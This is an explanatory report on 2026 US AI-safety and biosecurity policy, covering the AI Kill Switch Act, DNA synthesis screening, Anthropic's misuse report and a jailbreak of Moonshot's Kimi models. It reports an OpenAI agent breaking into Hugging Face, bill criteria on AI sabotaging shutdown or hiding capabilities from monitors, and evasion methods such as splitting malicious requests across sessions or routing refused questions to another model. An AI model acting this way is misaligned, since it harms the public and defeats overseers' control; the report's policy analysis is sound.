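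A Democratic bill in the Senate also concerns tracking AI security and safety incidents. PolicySoup's *S. 5061* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 21 July, so it too came before the Journal's story.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, on 23 July, two days before the Journal published. Reporters connected the bill with the OpenAI agent that had broken into Hugging Face. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, noted that it came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure. The break-in may have affected when Lieu and Moran announced the bill, but it didn't give them the idea unless they had heard about it early.

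The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

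The department could order a company to slow or shut down a system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

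Representative Lieu's office (2026) described this as a power over any system "that can cause catastrophic harm", and CybersecAsia described it in much the same way. The power in the bill is narrower. The department could give an order only after it had determined that an incident of one of these kinds had already occurred:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
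- The system hid a capability, intention or action from those monitoring it.
- The system did something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The events in the Journal's story don't fit easily into this list. Cisco's researchers were testing the chatbots, and the bill excludes structured testing. ChatGPT's users weren't testing anything, as far as anyone knows, but a chatbot that gives a user a forbidden answer isn't obviously pursuing a goal of its own. If ten people died in an attack that a chatbot had helped someone plan, the department might argue that the chatbot's conduct caused the deaths. A court would probably have to decide whether that was right, and a shutdown would come too late to prevent those deaths.

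Even the Hugging Face break-in might not count. It began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

One provision concerns individual users. It would require a company to be able to suspend any account that the company or the department identified as risking a serious incident or a violation of the law. OpenAI can already do this, as its bans showed. The bill wouldn't require companies to give the department the names of suspended users.

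Lieu and Moran's public arguments were about keeping control of autonomous systems, not about chatbots that answer dangerous questions. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," Moran said in an article republished by Representative Lieu's office.

### The letter on DNA screening

A letter from AI industry leaders came out more than seven weeks before the Journal's story, though CybersecAsia presents it as a response to the problems in that story. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates it to late on 3 June, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces it with the full list of signatories. The foundation, which Fortune (2026) describes as a conservative-leaning think tank, organized the letter with the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank.

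The signatories included the heads of the three companies whose chatbots Cisco tested: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also signed. David Relman and Kevin Esvelt, who had told The New York Times in April about dangerous chatbot answers, signed as well, as did the heads of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA.

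The letter asks Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. Laboratories can order custom genetic material online, and screening means that the seller checks both the order and the customer. Sellers already do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. Its members share a protocol for both checks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. The letter also asks sellers to keep records so that investigators can trace a dangerous order that gets past screening.

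DNA screening can work even when a chatbot's safeguards fail. Someone who persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a virus still has to get the genetic material, and the seller can refuse to supply it. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who signed the letter, called this the point "where digital ideas become physical reality" and described screening as one guardrail among several.

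Under voluntary screening, attackers can order DNA from a seller that doesn't screen. If nine out of ten sellers screened perfectly and the tenth didn't screen at all, an attacker who chose a seller at random would fail 90% of the time, but one who knew which seller to use would succeed every time. A legal requirement matters mainly because it would cover sellers that don't screen voluntarily.

The letter calls the evidence on present-day risks "genuinely mixed" and notes that scientists and governments recognized the case for screening decades ago. Its argument doesn't depend on the claim that chatbots already give attackers much uplift, which helps explain how it attracted both AI executives and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for scepticism about claims made for AI.

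The signatories also had interests in a screening law. It would put most of the work on DNA sellers, not AI companies, and sellers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to do the same. But those interests don't make screening less effective, and the sellers who signed were asking for rules they would have to follow themselves.

DNA screening does much less to address what most of ChatGPT's users asked about. It can flag DNA linked to toxins as well as to dangerous organisms, but people can get many poisons without ordering DNA, for example from a plant or a chemical supplier. Someone who already has a dangerous organism doesn't need to order DNA either.

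### Screening bills and the White House policy

Congress already had DNA screening bills when the letter appeared. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring sellers to screen orders and customers. Companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $750,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill would also cover every seller with US customers and provide for audits and simulated attacks on the screening.

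In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the existing DNA screening framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, on 24 June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) sent the science office a letter asking whether it had done so.

The replacement came on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* describes the rules and was published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the nonprofit that Wormuth leads. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in laboratories. It takes full effect in October 2027.

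Verified screening systems will report flagged DNA orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while AI companies will remain free not to report suspicious conversations. Treating the two differently makes some sense, because ordering genetic material takes money and a delivery address and is a much stronger sign of intent than asking a question. There will still be false alarms, since many legitimate researchers study dangerous organisms.

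The policy's main gap is that it covers only buyers with federal research money. A private company or an individual can still use a supplier that doesn't screen, and many people fear chatbots could help an attacker acting alone. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) found support for a law from both parties and from industry, but listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

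### Whether the July story moved Congress

No lawmaker or federal official appears to have cited Cisco's test. The two AI bills, the DNA letter and the Senate's screening bill all came before the Journal's story, and neither the AI bills nor the letter mentions Cisco.

Senior officials discussed the wider danger during the Biden administration, according to a Journal report cited by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet. Sputnik's article opens by saying that the White House and the Pentagon were worried about ChatGPT, which could be mistaken for a reaction to the July findings. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk life-science research, which Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, defended in the Journal's opinion pages. His principles quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026)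 concern researchers, their institutions and their funders, not chatbot safeguards.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) dates the House's DNA screening bill to 31 August, five weeks after the Journal's story. There is little reason to credit the Journal or Cisco for the bill, because by then the Senate bill on the same subject was seven months old and the open letter was almost three months old.

None of the bills appears to have become law by early December. The table gives the latest known position of each measure.

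| Measure | Introduced or issued | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 25 June 2026 | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 23 July 2026 | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November |
| Senate screening bill (S. 3741) | 29 January 2026 | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee; not law in mid-November |
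| House screening bill (H.R. 10197) | 31 August 2026 | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee; not law in mid-November |
| White House screening policy | 5 November 2026 | In force in stages until October 2027 |

LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists Moran as the reporting bill's only sponsor. An older, more modest screening bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, was on the House schedule for the week of 20 July, but it is unclear what happened to it.

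Any of these bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, which should help if the bill has to return next year. NTI was already aiming for a screening law early in the next Congress.

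The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers, Broadband Breakfast reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter rules, but no bill text had followed by the end of the month. Depending on the final wording, Congress might bar states from requiring AI companies to report dangerous users but create no federal requirement to do so.

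## Misuse disclosures and restricted access, September to December 2026

Companies had no federal duty to report misuse, so the public still learned about it from leaks, outside testers and the companies themselves. On 10 September Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on operations misusing Claude that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), called the report the company's most detailed account of misuse. Most of the report is about hacking, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, but one part describes five cases in biology.

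### The five biological cases

In all five cases, people got around the rules that keep Claude out of certain countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What the biological filter did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | Edited write-ups of the research | Had earlier blocked a grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
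| How pox viruses evade the immune system | Drafted a grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms, mainly as a source of medicines | Helped catalogue venom molecules and design new ones | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Helped with the research and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic built the filter mainly to stop novices from learning to make known weapons, so the filter let the work on venoms and toxins through by design. The pox-virus application proposed to weaken a virus, though Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

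Anthropic describes the people in these cases as working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. The company was worried because they worked on risky subjects, had links to states and tried to hide what they were doing. One grant application looked civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Another researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

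Some of the concealment is weaker evidence of weapons work than it looks, because anyone in a blocked country has to disguise their location to use Claude, including for vaccine research. Anthropic banned the accounts in the last two cases for breaking its country restrictions, which it could have done whatever the research was about.

The scientists themselves may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

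Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were "ordinary civilian science", and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rest had serious potential for harm.

### How reporters retold the cases

Anthropic wrote that people had used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Several reporters left out the "could". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". The headlines of Barmann's *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to Develop Biological Weapons* (2026) and Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) were similar, but the short summaries published with both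 articles were more careful. Leong's mentioned only "potentially dangerous biological research". ABC News kept the "could" in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026).

None of the five cases describes anyone building a weapon. Two began with funding applications, and Anthropic thought the bird-flu research was at a very early stage.

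One expert, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, went further than Anthropic. In the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber had reviewed the report before its release and may be right about some of the cases, but the published details don't establish that.

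Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. It put these scientists in a report about "threat actors", alongside Russian spies and extortion gangs, and its statement that it wasn't accusing them of intending harm is easy to miss.

### What the cases add to a test of safeguards

Cisco's researchers persuaded chatbots to answer. According to Anthropic, the people in the five cases did not have to do that, because they used a weaker model, asked for help that the filter allowed, or sent the question to another company.

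In the first case, the virus researchers were customers of an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Its developer built it to send a competitor's model any question Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer had presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal. An attack success rate for Claude would count each of those questions as a success for the safeguards, even if the user then got an answer from another model.

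The closest match to Cisco's result is in another part of Anthropic's report, about an Iranian user who was developing malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. Although this case involved software, and separate sessions rather than turns in one conversation, it suggests that judging requests one at a time is a weakness in real use as well as in tests.

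The cases also weaken OpenAI's argument that anyone planning severe harm would need help for weeks or months, and that a ban would interrupt them. A delay of a few days does little to stop a project that takes months. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partner companies under arrangements that kept no record of the conversations.

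The filters worked better than the bans. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models so weak that Anthropic thinks their help was mostly clerical. Cisco's May study could not have detected the filters' effect because it tested models without the filters used in finished products.

The report can't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can describe only people it caught. Anthropic also judged how much Claude had helped by reading the conversations, without a comparison group like those in the uplift trials. Because these were trained scientists, their cases reveal little about the people who asked ChatGPT about poisons.

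Anthropic says the cases aren't evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. It concludes that developers should check who their users are and keep records of what those users ask, as it does when it sells its most capable models. Outsiders can't check its account of the cases because it withheld the necessary details.

### Kimi and the limits of a ban

In the BBC article *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, Vallance (2026) reported on 29 September that the security firm Mindgard had got past the safeguards of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, gave Mindgard's researchers instructions for making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations.

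According to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), which reprinted the BBC's story, Mindgard had not shown that the answers would work but argued that the models should have refused to discuss such subjects at all. Much like the coverage of Cisco's July test, the story gives no success rate and no biologist's opinion of the answers. Mindgard, like Cisco, has a commercial interest in showing that AI systems need testing.

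Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. Mindgard said Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC had asked for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside input and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It also began an internal review and told Mindgard that in Moonshot's own tests the model had generally shown "a high refusal rate for these types of requests".

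Both companies can be right, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when a user persists. Conley and Chang found this in several closed models in May.

The bigger difficulty is that Kimi is an open-weight model. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a study by British and American government testers. Mindgard sent its first email on 27 July. Even if Moonshot had answered within the hour, it could have fixed only its own service and future releases. It can't alter downloaded copies, see what people ask them, or ban their users.

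Anthropic's report includes an example of this problem from outside biology. Someone who was probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service used Claude to write software for monitoring the country's mobile phones. The finished system used AI models running on local machines. When Anthropic banned the account, the design work with Claude stopped, but the surveillance system could keep running.

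Attackers still face some obstacles with open-weight models. The largest models need expensive computers, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can add their own filters and monitoring. But an attacker can look for a host without these safeguards, just as they can look for a DNA seller that doesn't screen orders.

Open-weight models also make the safeguards on closed models less effective. If a model anyone can download is nearly as good as Claude, a user whom Claude refuses can switch to that model and lose little in quality. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese developers of narrowing the gap in quality by training their models on Claude's answers. It says a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology even when the answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an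 obvious reason to stress this, but its claim about safeguards is hard to dispute.

Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that open models might end up in the wrong hands but could also help defenders. Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Woodward and Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, both want more effort put into identifying and prosecuting people who misuse AI. Authorities can prosecute people who misuse open models even though no developer can ban them, but may find them harder to identify without a developer's records.

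### Checking who is asking

The developers of closed models have begun giving vetted researchers fewer restrictions, which could reduce the over-refusal that the CDC reportedly ran into.

In November, Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the other form, which is open only to organizations that pass a check. Life scientists apply through one programme and security teams through another. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, which closes the gap that the virologists' platform had exploited.

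The restrictions seem to have little effect on most scientists. On a test of research tasks from across the sciences, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. The restrictions affect biologists more. When Anthropic released the previous version, it said that Fable would still pass professional life-science questions to its less capable Opus models, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*.

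Those substitutes are still quite capable. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the biology tasks passed to Opus 5, which had also drafted the pox-virus application in about an hour. Passing questions to a substitute model gives honest researchers useful help, but it may also help dishonest ones.

Anthropic had meanwhile made the filter more precise. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut Fable 5's handovers of biology questions to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic expected users to notice the change mainly in everyday questions, such as what a symptom or a lab result means. If the questions Fable 5 stopped handing over were all harmless, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier handovers had been false alarms. Anthropic could eliminate these false alarms without checking anyone's identity, which supports the view that better filters can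 ease the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

OpenAI launched a specialized model for biologists in April with *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and on 11 September it opened the model to eligible organizations around the world. It also vets organizations that want to use its mainline models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites them to apply and asks about them and their plans. A third scheme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, is for government partners and developers working on defences against biological threats.

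An application for access can establish that a laboratory exists, what it works on and who is responsible for it, none of which a filter can learn from the wording of a question. It is much less useful for establishing intent. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases were affiliated with credible institutions, so checking only their credentials might have let them in. Anthropic's country restrictions would have kept them out, but wouldn't stop a scientist with bad intentions at an approved university. Monitoring users after admission is therefore at least as important as vetting their applications.

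Restricted access also hinders legitimate researchers. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic set up the life-sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it announced new support for scientists. A health agency that hasn't enrolled before an outbreak begins could lose days to paperwork. Researchers who don't qualify may turn to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors for misuse.

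### Whether Cisco's test prompted any of this

No known evidence links these steps to Cisco's July test. Anthropic doesn't mention the test in its September report, its announcement of Fable 5.1 or its page about Mythos 5.2. The BBC's story about Kimi doesn't mention it either. Mindgard made its discovery in the same month the Journal published.

Most of the steps also had earlier origins. Anthropic had discovered several of its five cases by May. It first released one model in two forms on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and was already planning to let more organizations apply for the less restricted form. OpenAI's specialized model for biologists is even older.

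The August update to Fable 5's filter came two weeks after the Journal reported that chatbots were giving away too much information, but it seems unlikely to have been a response to the story, because it made the filter intervene less often. The story may have encouraged Anthropic and OpenAI to expand their vetting schemes, but neither company appears to have said so.
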